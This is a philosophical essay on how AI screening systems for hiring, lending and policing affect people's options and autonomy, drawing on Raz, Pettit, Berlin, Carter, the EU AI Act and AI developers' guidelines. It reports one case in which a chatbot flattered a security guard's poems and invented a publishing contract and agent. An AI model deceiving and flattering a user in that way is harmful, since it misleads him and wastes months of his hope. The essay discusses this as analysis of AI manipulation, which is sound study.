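# Respecting human autonomy when AI shapes people's options

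## What does it mean for AI to shape a person's options rather than her beliefs?

Employers use artificial intelligence to choose whom to interview, lenders to choose whom to lend to, and police forces to choose whom and where to watch. In each case, software estimates something about a person from records, and an organisation acts on the estimate. She may miss out on a job or a loan, or come under more police scrutiny, without any change in what she believes or wants. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a value distinct from fairness. On that view, a system could treat every group alike and still leave people with too little say over their own lives.

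Autonomy means self-government. The ancient Greeks applied the word to cities that ruled themselves, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy*, people did not widely think of it as a property of persons until the Enlightenment. Most philosophical work on it now concerns personal autonomy, a person's effective capacity to govern her life by her own beliefs and values. The word "effective" leaves open how much of this capacity lies in her mind and how much in her circumstances.

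In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs, values and motivations are her own, and not the product of manipulation or another distorting influence. She has agency when she can act on them, which for Prunkl means having meaningful options, ones that make a practical difference to her life. Either can fail without the other. A recommendation feed that exploits a user's weaknesses damages her authenticity but may leave her options unchanged. A racially biased program that keeps patients from medical care damages their agency, even though their beliefs, values and motivations may still be their own.

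Prunkl drew the distinction because official guidelines on AI all cited autonomy but had quite different aims. The European Commission's expert group wanted systems free of unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while the aim in other documents was for people to keep their power to decide. A policy can serve one of these aims and do little for the other. Rules against online manipulation, for example, do little to preserve people's power to decide.

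A person's *option set* consists of the alternatives she could in fact carry out if she chose to. *Option-side influence* adds options, removes them or changes what it takes to carry them out, without changing her beliefs or desires. *Belief-side influence* changes what she believes, wants or notices but leaves her option set the same. Option-side influence bears mainly on agency and belief-side influence mainly on authenticity, though the match is only approximate. For example, Prunkl also lists under agency the loss of skill that may follow when people hand their decisions to machines, which is a change in the person more than in her options.

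Philosophers disagree about whether having options is part of autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Marina Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires suitable external conditions, with John Christman, who holds that it depends on a person's own psychology, whatever her surroundings allow her to do. The entry suggests a compromise in which a person in poor surroundings can still be autonomous, but a person in better surroundings is more robustly so. Laitinen and Sahlgren take another middle position, treating material, economic and legal resources as preconditions of autonomy but not as part of it. On any of these views, a woman who knows how she wants to live but has no way to do it has lost something, so the dispute seems to be more about what to call the loss than about how serious it is.

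### The man in the pit

The best-known argument that options matter to autonomy comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend his life there, with enough food and water to survive. All his choices are trivial and short-term, and he cannot make a life out of them. *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025) retells the story with the example of choosing whether to scratch the left or right side of his nose. Raz pairs him with a woman on a desert island who is constantly hunted by a wild beast. Her choices are momentous, but they all concern staying alive, so she has no more room than he does to decide what her life should be about.

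The man in the pit may have a sound mind. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall stipulates that nobody pushed, tricked or manipulated him into the pit, and that he fell in by bad luck. If he still cannot lead his life on his own terms, then autonomy requires options as well as a sound mind and freedom from other people's control.

Wall offers a second example to answer the objection that the man is merely frustrated and that the first example relies on our pity. A person has almost no options but luckily gets the life she wants, and gets it precisely because she would have picked it, given the choice. She has no grounds for complaint about how things turned out, but she still lacks control, since whether she gets that life is not up to her and she cannot shape it herself. Wall also describes someone who deliberates over several options and then learns that the one she chose was the only one she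 had. She would probably feel that her choice had lacked something, and Wall thinks she would be right.

*Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) sets out Raz's three conditions for autonomy: adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. For Raz, an adequate range includes long-term choices, such as a career, as well as small ones. The options must be varied enough for a person to exercise the capacities that people have an innate drive to use. And not all of her choices can be about protecting the life she already has. A threat to break a pianist's fingers violates this last requirement, even though the pianist could still live well without the piano.

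Wall questions the idea that one range of options is adequate for everybody. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs farming to remain possible in a way that his neighbour does not, and Wall calls such options *vital*. More options are not always better, because some entice people away from plans they would rather keep. So to judge the damage when a system removes an option, one has to know which option it was, what the person had already committed to it, and what other options remain.

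Polanowska-Sygulska finds Raz's ideal of a self-made life anachronistic, and his allegories close to fairy tales, when she compares them with Shoshana Zuboff's account of companies that use data to tune and herd behaviour. But she is mostly worried about influence on people's beliefs. Screening software gives a reason to think that Raz's allegory of the man in the pit is still relevant, because the software can narrow what people are able to do without herding them.

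### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting an option

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, offers a more exact vocabulary. In a choice among three options, X, Y and Z, the options are mutually exclusive, they cover every possibility, and the chooser decides which one comes about. Another agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.

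Replacement typically works by attaching a likely penalty to an option. Suppose Y is speaking out in public, and an employer makes it likely that an employee who does so will be fired. She can still speak out, but only at the risk of her job, which is a different option from the one she had. Removal and replacement both change a person's options. Misrepresentation leaves X, Y and Z available, but she chooses among them with a false belief about at least one.

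In Pettit's terms, hiring, credit and policing decisions affect people's options in different ways. An employer's refusal removes the option of taking the job. A lender may also remove an option by refusing a loan, or may replace it by lending at a higher rate. A police flag usually removes nothing, but it replaces an ordinary option, such as driving through one's own neighbourhood, with one that is more likely to end in a stop.

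Pettit counts options as different only if the difference matters to the chooser or matters by convention. Sending an opinion to a newspaper by letter or by email is normally one option in two forms. By the same reasoning, an applicant rejected by one warehouse may lose no option if another with the same pay, hours and commute will hire her.

The requirement that options be up to the chooser raises a harder problem. Applying for a job is up to the applicant, but getting it isn't up to her until the employer makes an offer. One could therefore say that an employer who refuses her only fails to add an option, rather than removing one. Philosophers also disagree about how many of Pettit's forms are really interference; he notes that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only removal. Neither dispute affects the distinction between options and beliefs. However one describes the refusal, the applicant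 lacks the option of taking the job, and a change in her beliefs is not the reason.

### How a screening system reaches a decision

*Algorithmic screening* means using a computed score, rank or flag to decide who gets an opportunity or who receives official attention. It usually starts with data about people whose outcomes are already known, such as past employees, past borrowers or people who were arrested. The builders then pick an outcome to predict, which must be in the records, so "would be good at the job" becomes "stayed for two years" or "received high ratings from a manager". They fit a statistical model to find patterns that link the data to that outcome, then use the model to score new people.

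A score has no effect until somebody attaches a rule to it. With a cut-off, everyone above a certain number goes through, so an applicant's result depends only on her own score. With a ranking, a fixed number go through, such as the top twenty of three hundred, so her result also depends on the other 299 scores. She could raise her score and still lose her place to somebody who raised theirs by more. A person then decides whether to interview, lend or send a patrol, or the decision follows automatically.

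Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes these steps as translations of merit into a score, risk into a probability, and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Each translation involves discretion in choosing targets, proxies and categories. Ji concludes that such a system helps determine which options are available, rather than only evaluating people within a neutral set of options.

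Two organisations usually share that discretion. The *vendor* builds the system and tends to choose the training data, the outcome to predict and the form of the model. The *deployer* uses the system to make decisions about people. It chooses whether to buy the product, which decisions to use it for, where to set the cut-off, whether a member of staff reviews the results, and what to tell the people it turns down. This division varies. A large bank that builds its own model is both vendor and deployer, and a small employer may accept the vendor's suggested cut-off without realising that it has made a choice.

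Software has no duties, so it matters which people made which choices. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that an AI system is not a moral agent and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. There are still standards the system should meet, and the people who design and use it have a duty to make sure it does. Whether a screening system respects autonomy is therefore a question about the conduct of its vendors and deployers.

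A human reviewer at the last step changes less than one might hope. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can structure the choices of officials and institutions so thoroughly that the systems function as the real decision-makers, while people keep only formal authority. A recruiter may be free to hire any of 300 applicants, but if she opens only the top 20 files, she will never consider the other 280. Ji adds that research on human oversight mostly examines whether professionals judge well with the machine's help, and seldom examines how far the people being judged can question the result.

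### Ana's refusal

AI can take away a person's option without misleading her or changing what she wants. Suppose Ana applies to an insurance company for a job as a claims clerk. The company has bought a program that predicts whether an applicant would stay for two years, and it interviews only people who score at least 70 out of 100. Ana scores 61. The company writes to her, truthfully giving her score and the cut-off, explaining what the score predicts, and admitting that nobody read her application. Ana understands and believes the letter, and she has no false beliefs about the job, the company or herself. She wants the job as much as she did the week before, but she cannot get it because the company will not interview her.

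Ji recounts a real case that is close to the reverse of Ana's. A security guard in Guangdong, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts, showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a real address to meet an agent. The contract and the agent were invented. The chatbot had given him a false option without closing off any real publisher to him. He hoped for months, then took a train to the company's office with more than five hundred pages of printed chats. Honesty would have spared him most of this, but Ana has already been told the truth.

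The insurer has not necessarily wronged Ana. If three hundred people want one post, 299 will not get it, and a manager reading the applications by hand would also have rejected most of them. Wall separates an interest in having an option from a claim to it. Ana has the interest, but she has a claim only if that interest is weighty enough to put a duty on somebody else. One refusal also does not put her in the pit. If other insurers will consider her afresh, she has only slightly fewer options than before. The letter would be the same if she had spent fifteen years in claims work and this was the last office within reach, but her loss would be much greater.

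### Systems that work on both sides

Few real systems are as clear-cut as Ana's. Suppose a job site ranks vacancies and puts a suitable one on the ninth page. A user could still scroll to it and apply, so the ranking leaves her options intact and influences her beliefs by changing what she notices. Now suppose a recruiter receives a ranked list of applicants. The ranking influences the recruiter's beliefs by steering attention, but it also shapes the applicants' options, because those at the bottom lose the job as a result.

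Hiding an option can also amount to removing it, and there is probably no sharp line between the two. Pettit mentions agenda-setting as one way to remove an option, and a user can hardly take a vacancy that no search will ever turn up.

The distinction also blurs over time, because limits on a person's options can change what she wants. Prunkl counts adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what they can get, among the threats to authenticity. If Ana stops wanting office work after her tenth refusal, an influence on her options has also changed her desires. Ji goes further and argues that by ranking paths and formatting options, AI makes some futures seem reachable and others harder to notice, so a person may have plenty of options and still be unable to choose well among them. Ji supports this with philosophical argument and a few illustrations but does not measure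 how often it happens. Still, the argument is a fair reason not to judge a system by the number of options it leaves.

Ana's case deliberately leaves out these complications. Four accounts of respect for autonomy use different tests. One test is whether anyone manipulated her, that is, influenced her in a hidden way that exploits weaknesses in her decision-making. Another is whether anyone interfered, meaning that they made her choice worse. Republican philosophers such as Pettit ask whether she is subject to domination, which means that someone has the power to interfere with her more or less at will, whether or not they use it. In the capability approach, which *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) takes up in Martha Nussbaum's version, the test is what she is really able to do and be.

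## What does a ban on manipulation protect, and what does it miss?

Lawmakers and AI developers have already written rules against manipulation. Whether those rules are enough to make AI respect autonomy depends on what counts as manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

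### Manipulation as hidden influence

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is hidden. Persuasion offers a person reasons she can think about and reject. Coercion limits her options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. Persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but both happen in the open, and a victim of coercion can usually explain why she gave in. A victim of manipulation learns only afterwards, if at all, that she misunderstood her own motives, and she then feels used even though nobody limited her options.

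Deception is one form of manipulation on this account. A man who wants his partner to clean the house might lie that his mother is about to visit, so that the partner makes a rational decision based on a false belief. Manipulation can also work on desires and emotions rather than beliefs, as when a manipulator covertly tempts someone, seduces her or makes her feel guilty. He can also exploit cognitive biases, which are unreliable mental shortcuts, for instance by letting her know that other people have already agreed.

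Nudges are harder to classify. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein and refers to changes in the setting of a choice that are meant to affect what people choose. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria probably manipulates customers, because it relies on a bias they are unlikely to notice, but it may still be justified if the benefit is large enough.

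One of their examples is Uber's app, which in the late 2010s reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal, playing on their desire to keep making progress. Many drivers probably saw through this, and Susser and colleagues do not claim that every such prompt is manipulative. Either way, the app worked on what drivers wanted without changing their options, since they could still go home. Ana's insurer changed her options without working on what she wanted.

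Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms how a person decides, so the harm remains even if she ends up better off. Manipulation can lead her towards ends she has not chosen and can make her act for reasons that are not her own. Someone who eats better because of a hidden influence is healthier, but she no longer understands why she acts as she does. Manipulation is not always wrong, though, because the benefit may outweigh the harm, for example if it is the only way to save somebody's life.

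### Influence that is not hidden

People also manipulate one another openly, which doesn't fit this definition well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't try to hide the nagging or its purpose.

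One rival account treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, it covers little more than hypnosis and subliminal messages, but if it includes any non-rational influence, it covers far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Moti Gorin has also described a manipulator who uses only argument. James wants to inherit Jacques's fortune and knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if there were no God. He gives Jacques rational arguments for atheism, and Jacques accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped.

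Robert Noggle's account is closer to that of Susser and colleagues. For Noggle, a manipulator tricks someone into a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, a desire she has no reason to have, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous when the facts do not justify it. But emotional blackmail can work without a trick, because if Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, she may understand her position perfectly.

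Cases like Tonya's have led other philosophers to treat pressure short of coercion as manipulation. That account covers Irving but not Iago, so most of them accept that trickery counts as well. But it is then unclear what trickery and pressure have in common that makes both manipulation.

Of these accounts, only the pressure account covers changes to a person's options. Because of Irving's threat, Tonya can no longer refuse him and keep his friendship, so in Pettit's terms he has replaced one of her options with a worse one. Joseph Raz, by contrast, wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options".

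Most accounts of manipulation also require a manipulator with some intention or attitude, and it is often hard to find one when the influence comes from software. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines a social media user called Alice. Her feed shows her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her evenings at home, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. The algorithm has learned that this sequence gets clicks from people like her. Perhaps no employee intended it, and philosophers dispute whether a company or an algorithm can intend anything, so there may be no one to accuse of manipulation.

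Graff would therefore judge the influence by its risks. Other things being equal, it is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This suits automated systems better, because a company can be negligent without having a plan. But Graff's conditions for autonomy are that a person responds to good reasons and that her reasons fit her wider commitments. Both conditions concern how she chooses, so she can meet them while having very little to choose from.

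### The standard in law and in developers' documents

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

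The Act avoids part of the problem that Graff describes because it counts effects as well as aims, though the word "purposefully" brings some of it back. The Act does not define "manipulative". This article also does not protect options, since it applies only where a system distorts somebody's decision. Other parts of the Act come closer to protecting them. One bans certain kinds of social scoring that lead to unjustified treatment, and another puts recruitment and credit-scoring systems under stricter rules without banning them.

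The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The word "act" takes the value beyond a ban on manipulation, because people need options in order to act. But the value is an aim for the model's behaviour and does not entitle anyone to a particular option.

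Suppose Ana's insurer had used an OpenAI model to score the applications. The insurer would be directing the model's work, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Ana's interests would fall under other values, such as care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. It is not obvious how a model should balance the insurer's intent against Ana's interests. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples are too easy to help with difficult cases. An honest, lawful screening task that keeps somebody from getting a job seems to be one of those cases.

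In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses" or otherwise bypass people's rational agency. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic also wants Claude to support people's empowerment, reasoning that those who can get more of their own projects done are better able to direct their lives. That is a reason to care about options, but it mainly concerns the people Claude is helping, and in a hiring system that would be the employer.

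### Applying the test to Ana

The insurer did not manipulate Ana under Susser and colleagues' definition, because its letter was honest and exploited no weakness in her decision-making. The rival definitions give the same result, because nobody tricked her, pressured her or bypassed her reason.

The insurer would not have manipulated her even if it had sent a standard rejection that did not mention the software. It would have hidden something important, but it would not have been trying to get her to do anything. The secrecy would matter for other reasons. For instance, she could not correct a mistake in her record or argue that the cut-off was too high. But a person who objects to secret scoring on those grounds is relying on a different principle from the ban on manipulation.

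The ban might protect others in the hiring process, such as recruiters. If a vendor designed its rankings to exploit recruiters' habit of trusting whatever comes first, it could be manipulating them. Ending that practice would improve recruiters' decisions, but it wouldn't help an applicant who is near the bottom of a ranking that doesn't exploit this habit.

### Counting changes to options as manipulation

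One possible repair is to widen the definition, as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King did in the medical ethics book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) explains that they count an influence as manipulation if it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and works by changing a person's choices or how she perceives them. This includes adding or removing options, offering rewards, and making threats that she could resist.

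In an example from Joel Rudinow, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to grant the officer's request. The man has clearly manipulated the officer by giving him a false belief. It seems natural to say that he has manipulated the psychiatrist too, although she believes nothing false and he has only arranged her situation to suit himself.

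The wider definition makes manipulation harder to distinguish from other kinds of influence. It includes incentives, so, as Blumenthal-Barby points out, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would be manipulating her students. Coercion stays separate only because its threats are irresistible, which makes the difference one of degree. An employer who threatens to cut a worker's hours might be manipulating the worker if she has savings and coercing her if she has none. Claudia Mills avoids this problem by reserving the word "manipulation" for certain changes to how a person sees her choice and using other names for changes to the choice itself.

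The wider definition also doesn't cover Ana's case. Faden, Beauchamp and King were classifying ways of influencing what people do, and the insurer was not trying to influence what Ana did. If it had turned her down for the permanent job to push her into a worse-paid temporary one, that would count as manipulating her options. But she would have lost the same permanent job in both cases, so whether the insurer manipulated her depends on what it intended and not on how much she lost.

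Blumenthal-Barby's own proposal seems more promising because it drops the label "manipulation". She would ask whether an influence significantly blocks or burdens a person's options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and what the person thinks of it or would think of it. She would also ask what is appropriate given the relationship between the two parties. Ana's insurer blocked an option and was open about it. These questions cover both facts, while the manipulation test covers only the openness. Blumenthal-Barby designed them for attempts to change patients' behaviour, so they would need some adapting to cover refusals. Still, they show that one can ask about options without first deciding whether removing one is manipulation.

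### From single acts to illegitimate power

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, suggest a more radical change. They study the use of AI to gather people's data and target them with advertisements, recommendations and other interventions meant to shape their behaviour. Critics usually ask what such a system does to each user, which Benn and Lazar call the interactional approach. They think it is at least as important to take a structural approach, by studying the institutions that grow out of all these interactions and who ends up with power, knowledge and resources.

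Benn and Lazar's argument starts with individual users. In their view, manipulation need not be hidden, because many of our weaknesses affect us even when we know about them. They consider it more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads the person to a much worse option. By that measure, most targeted advertising was a fairly minor wrong, because the studies available in 2021 suggested that it rarely changed what a given person did, especially when the stakes were high. Those studies came before chatbots that can argue with a user at length, so they provide little evidence about the effects of such chatbots.

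An influence that is weak on each person can still be strong on a group. If a campaign moves a fraction of one per cent of voters, it may decide an election, although it had almost no chance of changing any particular voter's mind. Benn and Lazar call this *stochastic manipulation*. They do not think it gravely wrongs individual voters, since an attempt that will probably fail shows a person less disrespect than one that is sure to work. They worry instead that it lets a few people steer whole populations. It also damages trust, because citizens who believe that others are under someone's control have less reason to deliberate with them. Benn and Lazar conclude that the basic problem is illegitimate power. Companies have acquired this power through millions of separate agreements with users, which do not amount to a public decision to grant it.

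Screening does not fit their definition of automated influence, because an insurer that rejects Ana is not trying to shape her behaviour. But the question of legitimacy still applies quite well. If one vendor's score decides who gets interviews at dozens of insurers, the vendor has considerable power over the careers of claims clerks, who never agreed to it. It would have that power even if every insurer sent letters as honest as the one Ana received.

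This repair has problems too. An insurer normally has a right to choose its own staff, so we would have to explain when this kind of private power becomes illegitimate, and do so without the idea of manipulation, which no longer plays any part in the argument. The complaint would also not belong to Ana in particular, because Benn and Lazar hold that individuals have no personal claim to one distribution of power over another, and that a community has to decide such things together. That may be the right way to regulate vendors, but it leaves open what this insurer owed Ana. Benn and Lazar also have no ready remedy, since they argue that leaving the power with technology companies is bad and giving it to governments would be worse.

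### The case for a narrow test

Given these difficulties, there is a good case for keeping the definition of manipulation narrow, even though it then excludes Ana. Hidden influence is a distinct wrong. Ana knows what happened to her, so she can resent it, dispute it or apply elsewhere, while a victim of manipulation can do none of this until she finds out. Using the same word for both cases would make that difference harder to explain.

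A narrow test is also easier to apply to an AI system's own conduct. A developer can search a model's conversations for invented deadlines or appeals to a user's loneliness. It can also tell some users about a tactic and see whether it still works on them, although this would miss the weaknesses that, as Benn and Lazar note, survive disclosure. But conversations with one employer will not show whether an applicant has other jobs to go to, because that depends on what other employers do.

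Losing an option can be a matter of both justice and autonomy, since fair access to work matters partly because people need work to live as they choose. A defender of the narrow test might say that only justice is at stake, because the applicants the insurer rejected can complain only if it chose unfairly, and then only about the unfairness. But a lottery that permanently shut an experienced clerk out of claims work would be fair in one sense, and she would still be unable to carry on with the life she had built.

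The advantage in testing is also smaller than it looks, because the line between manipulation and good advice is hard to draw. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, reviews several attempts to draw it and finds none that works. Even true information can change what a person wants, so a rule against changing people's goals would forbid honest advice. An AI that did not care what its listener ended up believing would have no motive to manipulate her, but it would also be bad at explaining anything difficult. The essay is about hypothetical future systems, and its author wants a definition exact enough to build into their motives. A less exact definition is enough to check today's chatbots for flagrant cases, but the AI Act does not define "manipulative", so regulators and courts must decide the disputed ones.

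Anyone who thinks that manipulation violates autonomy but the loss of options does not faces a deeper problem. Sarah Buss has argued that manipulation does not undermine autonomy either. A manipulator does not take away his target's choice, since he relies on her to make it. Buss adds that self-governing people would not reject all such influence, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. One reply, described as plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that false beliefs make a person less able to achieve the ends she has chosen for herself, which reduces her autonomy in at least one sense. But the refusal has also made Ana less able to achieve her own ends. Anyone who answers Buss in this way has to accept that removing an option can reduce autonomy even without manipulation.

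## Is a person free as long as nobody interferes with her?

Many liberals hold that a person is free to the extent that other people do not get in her way. They can object to the loss of an option even if nobody tricked or secretly influenced her, so their view seems to fit Ana's case better than a ban on manipulation does. But it is hard to say whether the insurer got in Ana's way or only declined to help her.

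### Berlin on negative liberty

In his classic lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) distinguished negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without obstruction by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, calls this the predominant framework for thinking about freedom today, and writers on AI have relied on it. Berlin was wary of positive liberty because rulers had used it to bully people in the name of freedom, claiming to know what those people's "real" selves wanted.

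Berlin thought that a man who cannot jump ten feet in the air does not lack liberty, because nobody is stopping him. Poverty is a harder case, because a man who cannot afford bread will, in Berlin's view, call himself unfree only if he believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor, and that belief depends on a theory about the causes of poverty. Ana needs less theory to call herself unfree than someone who loses work in a recession, because the insurer told her in writing about the cut-off that excluded her.

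Berlin was less clear about intention. He wrote that coercion implies deliberate interference, but a few lines later he counted other people's part in frustrating a person's wishes "with or without the intention of doing so". This matters because software can exclude people by accident. Suppose a program misreads an applicant's two years in the army as unemployment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Friedrich Hayek counted only obstacles that people create intentionally, so he would not say that the error made her unfree. Hillel Steiner counts any obstacle that human action causes. Others count obstacles for which someone is morally responsible, which would include this error if the vendor had tested its program carelessly.

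Berlin thought that a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities are open to her, how hard each would be to carry out, how much each matters to her plan of life, how far people have deliberately opened or closed them, and how much her society values them. He doubted that anyone could add these up precisely, since possibilities are not separate things like apples. But he could still explain why the insurer's letter takes more freedom from a clerk with fifteen years' experience than from a school-leaver.

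Carter and Kramer (2008) point out in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* that defenders of negative liberty generally ignore what a person wants when judging how free she is. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become free by learning to want only what his master allows. So if Ana stops wanting office work after being turned down for the tenth time, she has not regained any freedom.

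### Counting combinations of actions

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, defends a stricter version, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible for her. On this view, she is unfree to enter a garden if her neighbour builds a three-metre wall that she cannot climb, but free to enter if the wall is two metres high and she could get over it with huge effort. She would also be free to enter if the neighbour opened a door in the wall and credibly threatened to kill her for using it.

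Carter defends this seemingly absurd claim by comparing threats with offers. Both work by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally have more effect than a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine takes away a driver's freedom to park there, the offer must too, but liberals do not usually think that offers make people less free.

Carter can still explain what the death threat does to a person's freedom by looking at combinations of actions. In *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, Garnett (2022) gives the example of someone who is free to visit the park or the beach today, but not both, because they are too far apart. Similarly, a mugger's victim can keep his wallet or walk home unhurt, but the threat prevents him from doing both, which makes him less free overall even though it doesn't remove any single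 action.

To measure overall freedom, Carter therefore counts the sets of actions that a person could perform together. Suppose P can do x, y or z, but only one of them. P has three sets available: {x}, {y} and {z}. Q can do the same things in any combination, which adds {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}, so Q has seven. Probability matters as well, because someone whom others are 99 per cent certain to stop is much less free than someone whom they are 1 per cent certain to stop. Carter calls the resulting total a person's *expected preclusion*:

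expected preclusion = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The sum has one term for each set of actions, and each p is the probability that other people would make that set impossible if she tried it. The higher the total, the less free she is. If others are certain to stop P from combining any of the three actions, P's total is 4, while Q's is 0.

We can treat a refusal as a kind of prevention for the moment, and suppose Ana is considering three things for next year: working for the insurer, renting a flat alone and taking an evening course. These form seven possible sets, four of which include the job. If there was an 80 per cent chance that the insurer would turn her away, and no chance that anyone would interfere with her other plans, her expected preclusion before the letter was 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. After the letter it is 4, because the refusal closes every set that includes the job.

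Carter wants a purely empirical measure, so he does not give a set of actions more weight because it is worth more to her. He argues that freedom is valuable partly because people cannot predict what they will want. A woman with no interest in claims work at twenty may need it at forty. But if a supermarket locked away sixty of its sixty-six brands of toothpaste, it might close more sets of actions than the insurer did, and nobody would think that Ana had lost more. Berlin can avoid this result because he considers how much each possibility matters to her plan of life, but this means his measure is not purely empirical.

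Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, also counts combinations, but he divides actions into three kinds. A person is free to do whatever she is able to do. She is unfree to do something if she could do it were it not for what other people do or are disposed to do. The third kind is whatever she is unable to do for other reasons, such as running a mile in under three minutes. Kramer needs this category because he measures overall freedom with a fraction. There is no limit to the things people cannot do, such as flying round the galaxy once, twice or three times, and counting them as freedoms or unfreedoms would make parts of the fraction infinite. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, argues instead that a person is always either free or unfree to do a given thing.

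Both of them think an unused power to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it, while Pettit thinks that having the power is enough. Garnett objects instead that people can be under coercive control without anyone preventing them from doing anything. Carter accepts that this can happen when a mugger is bluffing and would not have hurt a victim who refused, but he thinks such cases matter little in politics. Garnett would count coercion as a separate loss of freedom, but that would not change Ana's case, since nobody coerced her.

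### Did the insurer take anything away?

Raz's man in the pit shows that the source of an obstacle matters. Nobody pushed him, so for Berlin he has lost abilities but not liberty, and for Kramer he is neither free nor unfree to leave. If a passer-by has a rope but walks on, there is a further question of whether failing to help can make the man unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which snow blocks somebody's door and a person outside could easily clear it but does not. Felix Oppenheim, Steiner and Kramer deny that this omission makes the person inside unfree. Kristján Kristjánsson, David Miller and John Christman think that at least some omissions can make a person unfree, for instance when someone else is responsible for helping or could easily remove the obstacle.

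Refusals raise the same problem. To say that somebody has made a person's choice worse, one needs a baseline for comparison. This could be what she had before, what she would have had if the other party had done nothing, or what she is entitled to. Pettit quotes Niko Kolodny, who favours entitlement as the baseline wherever interference does not involve invading someone's body or property.

All three baselines favour the insurer. Ana did not have the job before she applied, she would not have had it if the insurer had done nothing, and nobody had promised it to her. Carter's account is more complicated. If she walked into the office and started processing claims, the staff would remove her, just as an airline would stop a traveller without a ticket. But even if they let her stay, she would not have a job, because a job also requires somebody to agree to pay her. So the insurer prevents her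 from using its office but only omits to employ her. If omissions do not count, then in Kramer's terms she seems to be neither free nor unfree to hold the job.

A loan also depends on another party's agreement, but money gives access to many other options. Suppose a woman needs a loan to buy a van for her business, and the lender refuses. The dealer will then stop her from driving the van away, so it is the dealer who prevents her, while the lender only fails to remove the obstacle. If the lender instead offers the money at a high interest rate, Carter would probably say that this adds an option rather than replacing one, because he thinks offers generally increase freedom and she had no loan before.

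Closing an existing account is different. The customer can no longer receive her wages or pay her rent through it, so she is plainly worse off than before. But if her contract lets the bank close the account with a month's notice, and the bank gave that notice, she is no worse off than she was entitled to be. It is not clear what would have happened if the bank had done nothing, because running an account is itself something a bank does. For Carter, the closure probably resembles firing an employee. It takes away something the customer was using to get others to let her do things, whether or not the bank had a right to take it.

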